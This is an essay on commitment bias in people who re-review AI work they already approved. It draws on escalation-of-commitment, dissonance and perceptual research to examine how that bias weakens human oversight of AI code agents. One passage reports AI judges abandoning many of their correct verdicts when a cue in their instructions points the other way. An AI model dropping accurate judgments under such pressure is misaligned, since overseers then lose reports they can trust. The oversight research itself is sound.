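# Commitment and consistency bias in people re-reviewing AI work they approved

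## What happens when a reviewer returns to AI work already approved

Commitment bias is people's tendency to judge evidence in favour of a decision because they made it themselves. It matters for AI oversight because people now approve large amounts of AI work, and some of those approvals turn out to be mistakes. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people respond to their own failing decisions, mostly using investment problems. Researchers know far less about how people respond when the decision was to approve AI work.

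Suppose an AI coding agent, a language model that carries out programming tasks by itself, proposes a change to an online shop's code for retrying failed card payments. A developer reads the change, sees that the automated tests pass, and approves it. A week later, a colleague files an incident report because some customers have paid twice for one order. The double charges began on the day this change and two others went live.

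The timing of the agent's change counts against it, and so does its subject, since faulty retry code is an obvious way to charge a card twice. The developer's own reading of the code, in which nothing looked wrong, is evidence in the change's favor and deserves some weight. But the developer could also stand by the approval for other reasons. They might search the two other changes harder than this one, or demand more proof than they would if a stranger had approved the code. Reversing can also damage their standing. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner found in *Staying the Course* that observers trust people more when they stick with a failing course.

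### Why oversight needs verdicts that can change

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that tries to let people, or weaker AI models, judge the work of more capable systems. In one proposed method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. In another, the reviewer receives a critique written by a second model. Both methods are meant to expose flaws, but Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) write in *Confirmation bias* that the ideal judge of a debate has no prior leaning and does not know which side the model under test favours. The developer at the shop meets neither condition, having already seen the agent's answer and formally approved it.

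Approving AI work is now most of what some people contribute to it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. On Anthropic's scale, an AI leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects course and approves the output.

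An approval that nobody withdraws keeps having effects, some of them through training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's preferences between answers, then train the language model to score well on it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor does something similar with live use of its product, turning users' responses to the agent into reward signals and shipping a new version of the model as often as every five hours. At that pace, more than thirty versions could appear in the week between the developer's approval and the incident report. Most feedback reaches Cursor within an hour of a suggested edit, so a correction that arrives after a week is late. One mistaken acceptance hardly matters among billions of words of user data, but a general reluctance to withdraw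 acceptances would matter because it would push the reward signal in one direction.

Approvals also determine what ships. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) call code review the primary human gate between an agent's output and deployed software. Once the payment code is approved, colleagues build on it, and an auditor who later finds the approval may take it as a sign that someone checked the code.

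*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the human as a verifier who can make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on two rates per round: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the human carries out the check wrongly. Suppose a reviewer misses a fifth of faults in each review. Two independent reviews would miss 4%. If the second review only repeats the first verdict, it catches no further faults and the figure stays at 20%.

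### Commitment bias against a fresh reviewer

To tell whether approving the work biased the developer, one needs to know what they would have thought if they hadn't approved it. Nobody can observe that for a single person, so the developer is compared with a fresh reviewer who has the same information but did not make the earlier decision. This comparison follows research on escalation of commitment, the habit of putting more resources into a failing course of action. For example, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2012) compared decision makers who were responsible for a failure with others who were not.

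Let $p$ be the probability that a reviewer gives to the change being sound, $I$ the information from the first review, and $E$ the incident report. Then

$$B = \text{average } p \text{ (approved; } I, E) - \text{average } p \text{ (did not approve; } I, E)$$

is the commitment bias, provided that chance decided who approved. If approvers average 60% and fresh reviewers 45%, $B$ is 15 percentage points. A negative $B$ is possible too, for instance if embarrassed approvers turn against the code faster than the evidence warrants.

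The condition about chance is there because people who approve a change differ from people who would have rejected it. They may be more lenient, or they may have seen something reassuring in the code. Equal information is just as hard to arrange in a working office. A colleague who first opens the payment code after the incident lacks whatever the developer learned in the first review, so a gap between their judgments could be entirely reasonable. But the developer may not have learned much. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An approver who barely looked has no extra evidence from the first review, and so has little reason to be more confident than the colleague.

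$B$ measures how much the approval changed the judgment. A fresh reviewer can also be wrong, so $B$ doesn't measure how far the judgment is from the truth.

Terms overlap in this literature. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives "commitment bias" as another name for escalation of commitment. In the payments case, the developer escalates by patching the agent's code for another week when reverting it would take less work. Commitment bias in the sense used here can appear earlier, while the developer is still reading the incident report and has done no further work on the code.

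Several other biases could produce the same stubborn developer:

- Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output. The developer trusts the retry code because a capable agent wrote it, and a fresh reviewer could trust it for the same reason.
- Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, wherever the belief came from. A colleague who had only heard that the agent was reliable might dismiss the incident report too.
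- Anchoring is a pull toward whatever came first. If the agent's own summary described the change as low-risk, that phrase could colour the judgment of anyone who started there.
- Sunk-cost reasoning counts past spending as a reason to continue. Here the developer keeps the change because the team has already spent two days fitting other code around it.
- Habituation is a decline in scrutiny with repeated exposure. A developer who has passed fifty agent changes may skim the next one, and Yu and colleagues did find approval rates rising with experience, but this describes a weak first look and says nothing yet about the second.

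Reviewers of AI work do not necessarily show automation bias. In a survey of 239 reviewers, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that they were less willing to accept AI-generated revisions than human ones without further explanation, even when both had passed automated tests. For refactors, which reorganise code without changing its behaviour, 146 respondents rated the AI's revision lower and 21 rated it higher. These are stated intentions, but they suggest that some reviewers are suspicious of AI work before they approve it. Reviewers who overcame doubts to approve it might be more committed to the verdict than those who had none, but this is a guess that the survey did not test.

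These causes are hard to separate by watching developers at work. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) observed 14 developers for about an hour each and sorted their actions into 15 categories of bias. Confirmation bias and automation bias have separate categories, anchoring and the sunk-cost fallacy share one called fixation, and defending one's own judgments falls under self-preference. One participant pasted in code from ChatGPT for reading a file and got an error. She repeatedly ran copies of the same code, blaming the environment, until she noticed that the file path was wrong. This may be a small case of commitment to accepted AI work, but it could equally be anchoring or ordinary trust in ChatGPT. We can't tell which without comparing her with a developer who met the same error in code that someone else had accepted.

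### When approved work comes back

Re-review, a later evaluation of the same work, happens at several points, most routinely when a revised version arrives. In *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, recommends that projects cancel an approval when new code arrives, since otherwise a developer can get one version approved and push another. The code-hosting service GitHub went a little further in *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023). An approval there also goes stale when there is a change in the last common ancestor of the proposed code and the branch it will join. If the right setting is on, GitHub then dismisses the approval and asks for a new one, which the same person can give.

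*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) applies the idea to single objections. It treats "resolved" as a claim about one revision, which a tool must check again when the code behind that claim changes. In the paper's tests, a policy that stopped checking after the first success caught none of the faults that came back. The revision-aware policy caught most of them and reached the same decisions as rechecking everything, with 34% fewer test runs after the comment. The policy determines when a concern should reopen, but a person still has to judge the reopened concern, and that may be the person who closed it.

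An incident, as at the online shop, is a harsher reason for a second review because the reviewer knows something went wrong before looking at the code again. Hindsight may then make the fault seem obvious to everyone, including fresh reviewers. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues to make such reviews systematic by having an organisation start from known defects and check how much human and automated review each had received.

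A critique from another model can also prompt an approver to reconsider. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invent problems. Approvers therefore have a legitimate reason to doubt a critique, which makes it harder to tell when they doubt it too much. The first verdict may also influence the critic. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested AI judges by adding a cue to their instructions that pointed to the opposite of the verdict they had reached without it. On 500 software-repair tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 abandoned 146 of its 395 correct verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned only 10 of 393. Depending on the model, a developer who mentions that the code has already passed review may get a less useful critique.

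The last of these occasions is an audit. In the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, independent auditors choose a piece of research or engineering and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they fail, work on it stops until they fix the problem. Responsibility falls on whoever directed the work and accepted its results, so the approver has to explain the work to someone who can halt it. Bodkin and colleagues expect audits to make people check more and rely less on automation, citing experimental evidence from Mosier and colleagues that feeling accountable has this effect. That seems a fair expectation for work still awaiting approval, but accountability might also give people a reason to defend work they have already approved.

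### The experiment that appears to be missing

No published experiment appears to have randomised whether people approved a piece of AI work and then measured how they judged later evidence against it. Recchia and colleagues say more broadly that little empirical work has been done on cognitive biases in scalable oversight.

A simple study could test whether approving a change affects how reviewers later judge it. Researchers could give every participant the same agent-written change and ask a random half to record a decision while the others only read it. Everyone would then see the same incident report and estimate the probability that the change caused the fault. The change should be one that almost all reviewers pass, because otherwise the participants who approved it would be a selected group.

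Existing experiments come close to testing what happens when a reviewer returns to approved AI work. In *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), 360 people sent a letter committing themselves to an investment, and all of them then withdrew, as the script required. The study randomly varied how an AI assistant responded to the cancellation, from compliance to hard resistance, but had no uncommitted group. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) asked 2,784 people to accept or flag figures that an AI had extracted from company emissions reports. It varied whether the AI's first three sets of suggestions were right or wrong, which tests the effect of early impressions of the AI, not prior approval. *What's the Difference?* (2026) discusses research in which clinicians and students made a diagnosis before seeing an AI's recommendation, so their earlier commitment was to their own opinion. *Learning from an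 Unknown DGP* (2026) also studies how people with a prior belief respond to an AI's advice.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) is the closest match in design, but it has no human subjects. It adapts psychologist Barry Staw's original 1976 escalation experiment for language models. In one condition, the model allocated research money itself and later learned how the investment had turned out. In another, it played a newly hired executive who inherited a predecessor's $10 million allocation. Replacing the model with a human reviewer and the investment with an agent's code would produce most of the missing study.

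Until someone runs an experiment that randomises whether reviewers have already approved the AI work, the evidence is indirect. Laboratory experiments on escalation compare people who chose a failing option with people who inherited it, usually with money at stake. A randomised trial in peer review studied experts revising scores they had already given, but to human work. In other experiments, people check AI answers, or judge AI debates while already holding an answer, but earlier approval is not randomised. Code-review records follow real reviewers, also without random assignment. Records from banks, auditors and inspectors let researchers compare the original decision-maker with a replacement, but do not involve AI.

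## Why an earlier approval could change later judgment

Part of an approver's stubbornness is reasonable, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, shows how much.

### How stubborn an approver should be

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The prior odds are the probability that the change is sound divided by the probability that it is faulty, before the incident report arrives. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting such a report if the change is sound, divided by the probability of getting it if the change is faulty. Then

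$$\log(\text{posterior odds}) = \log(\text{prior odds}) + w \times \log(\text{likelihood ratio})$$

With $w = 1$, this is Bayes' rule. A reviewer who discounts unwelcome evidence has a $w$ below 1, and at $w = 0$ the evidence makes no difference.

Suppose a careful review leaves the developer with odds of 9 to 1 that the code is sound, or 90%. An incident report then arrives that is 12 times as likely if the code is faulty as if it is sound. Given full weight, the report cuts the odds to 9/12, a probability of 43%, so a reasonable approver would now think the code slightly more likely to be faulty than sound. If the developer gives the report only half its weight, with $w = 0.5$, the odds fall to $9/\sqrt{12}$, or about 2.6, and the probability is still 72%.

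A newcomer who never read the code and knows only that it passed its tests might start at odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Giving the same report full weight lowers the odds to 4 to 12, or 25%.

The developer is now at 72% and the newcomer at 25%, a gap of 47 points. Information accounts for 18 of those points, because the developer read the code and the newcomer didn't. A fresh reviewer who had read the code would be at 43%, so the remaining 29 points are the commitment bias $B$.

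How much information the developer has depends on how good the first review was. Say the developer passes 90% of sound changes and 40% of faulty ones. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which raises the odds that the change is sound from 4:1 to 9:1. A developer who passes everything gains no information from a pass and should end up at 25%, like the newcomer.

Comparing percentages can also make a reasonable approver look unwilling to change their mind. Before the incident, the careful developer and the newcomer were 10 points apart (90% and 80%). Afterwards they were 18 points apart, although both gave the report full weight. The gap in log odds stayed at 0.81, so log odds are the safer scale for measuring $w$.

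Selectively discounting bad news distorts judgment more when the evidence is mixed. Suppose a later test favours the code exactly as strongly as the incident report counted against it. The two should cancel, leaving the developer 90% confident, as they were before the incident. But if the developer gives the report half its proper weight and the test its full weight, their confidence rises to 97%.

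A low $w$ can also have causes other than the earlier approval. Some people underreact to all evidence, whether or not they have approved anything, so the relevant measure is the difference between the approver's $w$ and a fresh reviewer's. If the colleague who wrote the report has blamed the wrong change before, a weaker reaction is correct, because the report's likelihood ratio is closer to 1 than it looks.

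### Justifying the decision to oneself

The oldest explanation for a low $w$ is that admitting the mistake is painful. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when two of their beliefs conflict, and that they try to relieve it. *Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes the experiment that made the theory famous. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith gave people a boring task and paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting. The people who got $1 were more likely to say afterwards that the task really was interesting. Festinger thought this was because $1, unlike $20, was not a good enough reason to lie, so the people who got it came to believe what they had said.

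Staw applied this idea to failing investments in a 1976 experiment. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, by Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, describes the self-justification hypothesis, which holds that people responsible for a failure persist because they need to justify their first decision to keep a good opinion of themselves. The developer would find it hard to believe both "I am a careful reviewer" and "I approved code that charged customers twice." Concluding that one of the other two changes caused the charges would remove the conflict.

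If this is right, the bias should persist in private, because the developer is defending the decision to themselves. It should also depend on how freely they approved. If company policy obliges reviewers to approve any change that passes its tests, the policy, like the $20, gives them an outside reason for what they did, so evidence against the code doesn't threaten their self-image. An audience might also excuse a reviewer who had no choice, so the useful comparison is between free and obliged approvers who both answer anonymously.

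Dissonance theorists have sometimes made the stronger claim that evidence against a belief can strengthen it, which would make $w$ negative in the equation. The famous case is *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book in which Festinger and two colleagues described a small group that supposedly believed more firmly and sought converts after the flood it predicted never came. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed archives to show the reverse, that the leader recanted, the group dissolved and the recruiting stopped. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, psychologists who defend the theory, reply in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026) that it never implied that beliefs always intensify or stay intensified. They point to a 1975 experiment in which Christians who accepted an article denying Jesus's divinity then reported stronger belief in his divinity. A reviewer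 of payment code has much less at stake, so a $w$ between 0 and 1 is the more plausible worry.

### The failed replication

A larger challenge to the dissonance account concerns choice. After the $1 experiment, researchers came to think that people change their attitude to fit what they did only if they felt free to refuse. The standard test is the induced-compliance experiment, in which participants write in favour of something they oppose and researchers vary how free participants feel to say no.

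Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this test with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, which had ten people in each condition and found a very large effect, with group averages 2.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's $d$ = 2.40). A later meta-analysis put the typical effect in such experiments at $d$ = 0.81.

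In most of the laboratories, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees. The experimenter simply told the first group to begin, but stressed to the second that taking part was voluntary, asked whether they were willing, and had them sign a form. A third group was equally free to refuse but wrote about other policies that the university might examine. Everyone then rated the fee increase from 1 to 9.

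Being free to refuse made no difference to how students rated the fee increase. Those who freely wrote in favour of higher fees rated the increase 2.60 on average, and those told to write in favour rated it 2.66 ($d = -0.03$, 95% interval −0.10 to 0.04). The group that wrote about other policies averaged 2.14, so arguing for higher fees did make students slightly less hostile to them ($d = 0.26$ for the free writers).

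Dissonance could still explain the half-point shift, since students who argued for higher fees reported more discomfort and inner conflict than students who wrote about other policies. But among the free writers, the most uncomfortable students ended up the least favourable to the increase, which is hard to explain if discomfort drives people to change their minds. Vaidis and colleagues designed the study to test the effect of choice and treat these analyses as exploratory. They also discuss a simpler possible explanation, self-persuasion, in which people who spend five minutes thinking of arguments for a position find some of them convincing.

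Self-persuasion would affect some reviewers of AI work more than others, because approvals take different forms. A developer who wrote a paragraph on why the retry code was safe has done roughly what the students did, and should be harder to persuade otherwise than one who only clicked "approve". Nobody seems to have compared these two kinds of approval.

Defenders of the theory answer that the instructed students weren't constrained enough. Those students rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, compared with 6.50 for the free writers. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones argue that people near the middle of the scale already felt free enough to experience dissonance, so both groups changed their attitudes. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling rather than by assigned group. Among students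 who argued for the unpopular policy, only those who reported high freedom changed their attitudes to match their essays.

Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues reply in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that this is a correlation. A student who strongly opposes higher fees may feel less free while arguing for them and also be less willing to change their mind. Sleegers and colleagues also found nine earlier experiments that reported support for the theory even though their low-choice groups felt freer than the replication's. Nearly all the earlier experiments on their list had fewer than 40 people per condition, compared with an average of 1,274 in the replication.

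In a 2026 column, the Harmon-Joneses add that Croyle and Cooper's 1983 study was a poor choice to replicate because it found the attitude change in only one of its two experiments. That criticism is fair, but the same fact is also a reason to trust the original result less.

The replication weakens the claim that free choice makes people defend a decision, which the self-justification account of commitment bias depends on. It is less relevant to the developer, because the students knew all along that they were arguing against their own view, while the developer believed the code was sound when approving it and learned of the problem later. Experiments on people responsible for a failing investment are closer to the developer's position in that respect.

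### Avoiding a certain loss

Self-justification depends on what the developer believes, but Glen Whyte proposed in 1986 that people might persist with a failing decision simply because of how they weigh losses. He drew on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and will gamble to avoid a certain loss. As Schultze and colleagues summarise the argument, people responsible for a decision see bad news about it as a loss, so they take more risks than people who were not involved and don't see it that way.

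The team at the shop has spent two days fitting other code around the agent's change. Reverting the change would certainly waste those two days. Suppose keeping it is equally likely to lose the team no time or four days. The expected loss is two days either way, but people usually feel the second lost day less sharply than the first. If displeasure grows with the square root of the days lost, the certain loss produces $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, units of displeasure, while the gamble produces $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{4}$, or 1, unit on average, so the developer keeps the code.

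A newcomer may treat the two days as already gone. From that starting point, reverting changes nothing, while keeping the code could win back two days or lose two more. In prospect theory, losses also weigh more than equal gains, so the newcomer reverts. The two people face the same choice but measure gains and losses from different starting points.

In this example, the developer can agree with a fresh reviewer that the code is 43% likely to be sound and still refuse to revert it. An experimenter could detect this by asking for the probability and the decision separately. If loss framing alone explains the refusal, approvers and fresh reviewers will agree on the probability but disagree on what to do. A study that records only whether people reinvest, or only whether they withdraw an approval, can't distinguish a changed belief from a greater willingness to take risks.

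The effect of loss framing should also depend on wording. "Write off two days of work" and "stop customers paying twice" describe the same revert, but the second presents it as a gain. The effect should be weak when the approver has invested little. Someone who approved the change in thirty seconds and built nothing on it has little to lose by reversing the approval, unless they count the mistake itself as the loss.

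### Looking consistent to others

A developer might also privately estimate 43% but tell the team 72%. Dorison and colleagues found that observers trust people more for sticking with a failing course, which gives the developer a reason to report the higher number. Reversing the approval also draws attention to the first review. Until the cause of the double charges is known, nobody can be sure that the developer missed anything.

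This explanation requires an audience, so the gap should disappear when approvers answer anonymously. It should remain if the cause is self-justification or loss framing. The gap should also depend on what the audience admires. In a team that praises people for catching their own errors, a developer might exaggerate their doubts in public, which would make $B$ negative.

Reviewers may also want to look fair. Schultze and colleagues cite research showing that people like to keep up an "illusion of objectivity", and they expect this to make people seek criticism of a decision that has already lost money. A developer concerned about their reputation might therefore make a show of reading the incident report closely and still say the code is fine.

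A promise of privacy could come too late, though. After a week of defending the code in meetings, the developer may have come to believe their own arguments for it, much as the students may have persuaded themselves about tuition fees. In that case, 72% would be a sincere answer even in an anonymous survey. To avoid this problem when testing the reputation account, a researcher would have to promise privacy before the reviewer first defends the work.

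### Treating the verdict as a fact

An earlier approval may change later judgment even without embarrassment, losses or onlookers. People might treat their earlier verdict as if someone had confirmed it. The best evidence for this comes from experiments on vision, where participants have almost nothing at stake.

Luu and Stocker (2018), in *Post-decision biases reveal a self-consistency principle in perceptual inference*, showed people a pattern of short lines for half a second. Participants first said whether the pattern's overall tilt was clockwise or counterclockwise of a reference direction, then used a joystick to set a line to match the tilt they had seen. The true tilt was always within 21 degrees of the reference direction, and the researchers made some patterns noisier by varying the angles of the individual lines. The analysis included only nine people, but each completed at least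 1,800 trials.

Participants estimated the tilt as too far from the boundary, on the side they had just chosen. Someone who had answered "clockwise" to a pattern tilted only slightly clockwise tended to reproduce it as clearly clockwise. The error grew as the pattern became noisier and as its true tilt came closer to the boundary, so it was largest when the first answer was least certain.

Luu and Stocker explain this with a model they call the self-consistent observer. Let $\theta$ be the true tilt and $m$ the person's noisy impression of it. The observer first picks the likelier category $C$, clockwise or counterclockwise:

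$$\hat{C} = \arg\max_{C}\; p(C \mid m), \qquad p(C \mid m) \propto p(C)\int p(m \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid C)\,d\theta$$

When it is time to estimate the tilt, the lines have gone and the observer has only a memory $m'$ of the first impression, with some noise added. An observer who treated the two questions separately would report the average tilt given that memory, $\int \theta\, p(\theta \mid m')\,d\theta$. The self-consistent observer also takes the earlier answer as given:

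$$\hat{\theta} = \int \theta\, p(\theta \mid m', \hat{C})\,d\theta, \qquad p(\theta \mid m', \hat{C}) \propto p(m' \mid \theta, \hat{C})\,p(\theta \mid \hat{C})$$

The bias comes from the last term, $p(\theta \mid \hat{C})$, which is zero for every tilt on the side the observer rejected, so the calculation excludes the possibility that the first answer was wrong.

A simplified version, with 6 degrees of bell-curve noise and all tilts up to 21 degrees equally likely, shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose a person has answered "clockwise" and remembers a tilt of 2 degrees clockwise. If they treated the questions separately, they would estimate about 2 degrees, but the self-consistent observer estimates 5.6. If the memory has drifted to 2 degrees *counterclockwise*, the self-consistent observer still estimates 4.1 degrees clockwise, so evidence against the first answer only makes the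 estimate a little less extreme.

In a further experiment, Luu and Stocker replaced the participants' own decision with a coloured cue that showed, at the start of each trial, which side the tilt would be on. Participants answered an unrelated question about the cue's colour before estimating. Their errors were nearly the same as when they had chosen the side themselves. Relying on the cue made sense, because it was always right and participants knew it. Oddly, people relied just as heavily on their own answers, which were sometimes wrong.

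This result counts against a simple explanation based on commitment. If a supplied verdict biases people as much as one they reached themselves, a colleague who hears that "this code passed review" and takes it as settled could be as biased as the developer who passed it. The bias may not even require an explicit verdict. Luu and Stocker fitted their model to another group's experiment in which participants estimated a direction without having to say which side of a boundary it was on, and the estimates still split into two clusters, one on each side.

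Relying on an old verdict can be reasonable, because memory for visual detail fades within seconds and the first answer drew on a fresher impression. Luu and Stocker calculate that people who ignored their first answer would have contradicted it far more often than participants did, which was in 4% of trials. A week after the review, the developer probably remembers the approval much better than the code. But the developer can reread the file, which the participants could not do with the lines.

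The model also can't apply literally to the question of whether the code is sound, because an observer who took that as given would remain certain of it whatever was in the incident report, and developers do sometimes withdraw approvals. The model better fits the smaller judgments that follow an approval, such as how serious an odd-looking line is or whether a log entry needs explaining. A reviewer who makes each of these judgments on the assumption that the code works will find little reason to question that assumption.

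Luu and Stocker liken their results to the way people rate an option more highly after choosing it over another they had rated equally. But Keith Chen and Jane Risen argued in 2010 that choices also reveal preferences the first ratings missed, so the gap between the two options' ratings could widen without anyone changing their mind.

### When new evidence follows the verdict

The people in Luu and Stocker's experiments saw no new evidence after their first answer. Talluri and colleagues (2018) came closer to the developer's situation by adding evidence after a choice. In one task people judged directions, and in another they judged whether a series of numbers averaged above or below 50. In both tasks, they saw one batch of evidence, chose between two options, saw a second batch and then gave an estimate.

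*Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence*, a later paper from the same group, sets out how they measured the bias. They fitted two equations, one for trials in which the second batch agreed with the choice and one for trials in which it disagreed:

$$y_{\text{agree}} = w_1 X_1 + w_2 X_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad y_{\text{disagree}} = w_1' X_1 + w_2' X_2 + \text{noise}$$

Here $y$ is the final estimate, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the two batches. The bias is $w_2 - w_2'$, the extra weight people give new evidence when it agrees with them, and it was positive. This is a selective discount like the one that kept the developer at 72%, although these weights apply to angles and numbers and don't convert into the $w$ of the Bayesian formula.

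People may discount evidence against their earlier judgment without ignoring or misperceiving it. *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* reports, from measurements of brain activity, that the bias lies in how people use evidence for their next judgment. The researchers found no sign that the brain registered this evidence less precisely. *Categorical judgments do not modify sensory representations in working memory* likewise concludes that a judgment biases later estimates without changing the stored impression. If something similar happens when a developer reads an incident report, the developer takes in the facts as well as anyone but weighs them wrongly.

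That would make the bias hard for people to notice in themselves. Schultze and colleagues observe that people can easily keep their search for information balanced by reading as much on one side as on the other. Weighing that information evenly is harder, because a conflicting claim immediately attracts more attention, and people find more wrong with a claim when they look harder at it. The developer may feel that they are being thorough with the incident report, even though they examined the passing tests less closely.

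*Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* reports two experiments in which people who had made a simple visual choice then looked more at evidence for the option they had picked. This affected their later choices only when they controlled the sampling themselves. A developer deciding which logs to open has that control, and could read each log fairly but still end up with a one-sided set.

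It is less clear that this bias requires a decision. *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference* (Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that shows a similar bias without ever committing to an answer. The observer's current belief influences how they interpret the next piece of evidence, and that interpretation then counts as new support for the belief. Depending on the task, the belief can harden early or fade as newer evidence comes in. A fresh reviewer who had read the payment code and thought well of it could make the same error, so the error would cancel out of $B$. Some of what the perceptual experiments measure may therefore be ordinary confirmation bias, with approval adding little.

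### What should make the bias go away

All four explanations could be true of the same developer, and any of them could produce the same 29-point gap. They differ in what should close it. Bringing in someone new should help under almost any of them, so a successful handover would be little evidence of the cause. Privacy is a more informative test because it should work only under the reputation account. The entries for self-consistency are the least certain, since Luu and Stocker varied neither privacy nor rewards.

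| Explanation | Does a new reviewer remove the effect? | Does privacy? | Does a changed incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Yes, the newcomer has no decision to defend | No | Mostly no, though an outside reason for the original approval should weaken it |
| Loss framing | Yes, unless the newcomer also counts past work as a loss | No | Yes, if reverting no longer feels like a loss |
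| Reputation for consistency | Yes, unless the newcomer is protecting the approver | Yes, if promised before the first defence | Yes, if colleagues give credit for corrections |
| Self-consistency | Only if the newcomer doesn't take the old verdict as settled | No | Probably not |

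## Laboratory experiments on people responsible for a failing choice

Staw's 1976 experiment introduced the comparison between people who chose a failing option and people who inherited it, and researchers have reused his investment task since. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) used Staw's case materials and reprinted the figures.

### Staw's investment task

Each participant plays an executive at a fictional company with two divisions, one for consumer products and one for industrial products. Ten years of accounts show both in decline. The industrial division's annual earnings have fallen from $15.3 million to a loss of $0.8 million, and the consumer division's from $14.4 million to a loss of $0.6 million. The task then has three steps:

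1. The participant gives an extra $10 million for research and development to one division and briefly writes down why. Splitting the money is not an option.
2. The story jumps forward five years. Half the participants learn that their division has returned to a profit of $1.3 million while the other is losing $4.2 million a year. The other half see the same figures the other way round.
3. The participant divides another $20 million between the two divisions in any proportion.

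Members of the control group skip the first step and instead read that they have just taken over from an executive who picked the division. They then see the same results and divide the same $20 million. Here, "choosers" are the participants who picked the division themselves, and "inheritors" are those in the control group.

In Staw's experiment, participants who had chosen a division themselves and then saw bad results put 64.8% of the new money back into it, compared with 46.0% for those who saw good results. This difference alone is weak evidence of commitment, because anyone might think a struggling division needs the money more. Staw's evidence for commitment was that bad results raised reinvestment more among participants who had made the original choice than among those who had inherited it.

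Inheritors therefore serve as fresh reviewers, since participants are randomly assigned to make or inherit the first decision and everyone reads the same accounts. But only choosers write down reasons, so some of the difference between the groups could come from self-persuasion rather than the choice.

### Which evidence people ask for

Staw's participants had only the accounts, whereas a real executive would ask for reports. In 1987 Conlon and Parks let people request one more piece of information before reinvesting, from a list of two items about the project's future and three about its past. People who had chosen a project that failed mostly asked about the past, while everyone else mostly asked about the future. Conlon and Parks concluded that people whose decision has failed look for information that defends it, and many later papers repeated the claim.

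Schultze and colleagues doubted that this result showed self-justification. The experiment had only 12 people in each condition, and the item requested most by people whose choice had failed was a report on the last five years of research projects, with reasons for their successes and failures. Anyone deciding whether to continue would want to read that. A separate group recruited by Schultze and colleagues rated the report 7.9 out of 10 for usefulness in the next decision, against an average of 6.2 for the other four items. The group also thought that information about the past was less useful for self-justification than information about the future.

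Schultze and colleagues then reran the study at the University of Göttingen with 269 students. On the original list, choosers and inheritors differed only marginally (p = 0.07), and the article's text and table give opposite directions for the difference. A second list had two expert statements defending the original decision and two criticising it. It was a cleaner test because a pretest group had found the statements equally useful for deciding what to do next. Among people facing bad results, 39% of choosers and 30% of inheritors asked for a defence. Both groups mostly wanted criticism, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

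Participants in that experiment could request only one item from each list and never read it. In Experiment 2, 204 students could read up to six of 12 expert reports, half of which recommended reinvesting. To make choosers feel more exposed, the experimenters told them their photograph and decisions would appear in a conference presentation. Even so, both groups chose almost equal numbers of favourable and critical reports. With this many participants, the experiment had a 94% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

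These results seem to conflict with the visual experiments, where people looked more at evidence for the option they had picked. The losses may explain the difference, since Schultze and colleagues cite earlier research in which people stopped preferring supportive information once their decision had gone badly or researchers described the situation in terms of losses. If so, a developer may search for evidence fairly after an incident report but less fairly in a routine second look, when nothing has gone wrong.

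### How people judge what they read

A balanced search leaves room for an unbalanced reading. In Experiment 3, 164 students chose four of eight expert reports, read them, and rated each from 0 to 10 for credibility, relevance and the author's expertise. Twenty other people had already rated the same reports without making any investment decision, which gave the researchers a neutral baseline. For each participant, the evaluation bias was

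$$\text{bias} = \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i\,(r_i - n_i)$$

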